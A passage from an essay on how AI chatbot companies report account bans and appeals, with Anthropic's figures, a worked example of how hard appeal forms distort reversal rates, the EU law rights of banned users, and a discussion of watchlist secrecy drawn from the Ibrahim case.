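Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes figures on its bans and appeals every six months. The latest figures are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the earliest in the table are from its *Platform Security* (2025). The percentages are calculated from the rounded counts.

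| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals reversed | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

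These bans cover every kind of violation, so they are weak evidence about threats in particular. The 2026 pages also include breaches of the company's terms and use from unsupported countries, whereas Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) mentioned only its usage policy. The broader description can't explain the jump in 2026, because Anthropic was already using it for late 2025. The company may have made more mistakes in 2026 or corrected a larger share of them, and its totals fit either explanation.

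They also leave the error rate very uncertain. If every mistaken ban led to a successful appeal, and Anthropic reversed only mistaken bans, there were 42,000 mistakes in the first half of 2026. If people who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, there were about 1.2 million. The first assumption understates the errors, since some wrongly banned users give up. The second probably overstates them, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. Neither figure is a firm limit, as the reviewers of appeals also make mistakes.

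A company can improve its reversal rate by making appeals harder. Suppose it bans 10,000 users, 100 of them wrongly. On appeal, it reverses 80% of the mistaken bans and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Easy appeal form | Difficult appeal form |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 50 | 10 |
| Other banned users who appeal | 198 | 198 |
| Mistaken bans reversed | 40 | 8 |
| Correct bans reversed | 10 | 10 |
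| Share of appeals reversed | 20% | 9% |

The difficult form halves the reversal rate and leaves 32 more innocent people without their accounts. More than half of the reversals under it are mistakes. To learn how many bans are wrong, the company has to review a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed.

OpenAI's figures are harder to use. Its transparency page for the first half of 2026 gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals, and data on European complaints is in separate files. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that these files class some warnings as suspensions and can count several actions against one piece of content. Dividing reversals by "suspensions" would therefore understate the reversal rate.

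Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. By Maynard's count, very large platforms that disclosed outcomes for the second half of 2025 reversed their decisions, fully or partly, in 39.1% of the complaints they decided. That is about 12 times Anthropic's rate for the same months, but most of the platforms' decisions concerned posts and videos, and TikTok, Meta and Google dominate the total.

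Outside appeals have their own problems. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a certified body that hears disputes, including those over account suspensions, about six social media services but no chatbots. RTÉ reports that the body issued more than 10,000 decisions in the year to March 2026. When a platform doesn't send the disputed content, the user wins by default, and such defaults made up the vast majority of the Irish decisions in an RTÉ report. A default doesn't show that the platform's original decision was wrong. These bodies' decisions also aren't binding under EU law, so a user can win and remain suspended.

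### Rights under EU law

European law gives flagged people several rights, though none covers every case.

| Provision | What the person gets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Protection from significant decisions made solely by software | Exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions a law authorises |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Specific reasons for a restriction, including whether software was used | Applies to hosting services; not to action an authority has ordered |
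| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A free complaint for at least six months, which software may not decide alone | Applies to online platforms; most small companies are exempt |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies to most uses listed as high-risk; other laws can restrict it |

When a company relies on the contract or consent exception in Article 22 of the GDPR, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a company that sells threat scores may have these duties too.

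The Digital Services Act was written with posts and videos in mind, so it is less clear how it applies to private chats. OpenAI includes ChatGPT in its report under the act, while Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the act covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. A banned user's rights may therefore depend on which feature they were using.

Article 86 will be of little use until December 2027, when the AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk uses begin. Even then, the list of those uses doesn't obviously include a chatbot company's search for violent users.

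Security work has wider exceptions. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The GDPR lets governments restrict rights for national or public security if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Police work against crime falls under a separate directive rather than the GDPR. That directive allows a law to authorise harmful decisions by software alone, but the law must at least give the person a right to human intervention. Police may withhold information if disclosing it would damage an investigation, and the person can then ask the data protection authority to check the file for them.

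### The case for secrecy

Alsup accepted much of the government's argument for secret watchlists. Telling people that they are listed would help terrorists plan around the list, just as announcing an investigation would warn a drug trafficker. And if officials tell innocent people that they aren't listed, anyone who is refused an answer can infer that they probably are. Chatbot companies have a similar worry, since a user who knows exactly which words triggered an alert can avoid them next time.

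These are good reasons for secrecy before anyone acts. Once an airline has turned a traveller away, secrecy protects less because the traveller already knows that something is wrong. Alsup therefore let the government keep its lists secret until it took concrete action against someone, and required a remedy only then. For harder cases than Ibrahim's, he suggested that the government might give a general summary, or interview the person about its concerns without revealing its evidence. A company can likewise tell a banned user which message led to the ban without disclosing the score or the software's instructions.

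A judge can also review material that is withheld from the person affected. In its ruling on airline passengers, the EU's highest court held that travellers must be able to understand enough about how the screening criteria work to decide whether to go to court, even if they don't see the criteria at that stage. If they do go to court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and the traveller must be able to as well unless state security is at risk. Showing the material only to the judge protects screening methods better than open disclosure, but the traveller can't rebut a false statement that only the judge has seen.

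In Ibrahim's case, the government's secrecy mostly hid a mistake. The government first said that neither side could use evidence it withheld as a state secret, then argued that the case should end because that evidence was missing. Judge Alsup had to clear the press and public from the courtroom at least ten times, yet he found that disclosing the error on the form had exposed no worthwhile methods or sources.

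Some people identified in a look-back will still be under investigation for other reasons, and notifying them at once could compromise that investigation. The police can delay the notice in those cases, but someone outside the investigation should set a date for reconsidering the delay. The correction doesn't have to wait, because deleting a false match from a database doesn't tip anyone off.
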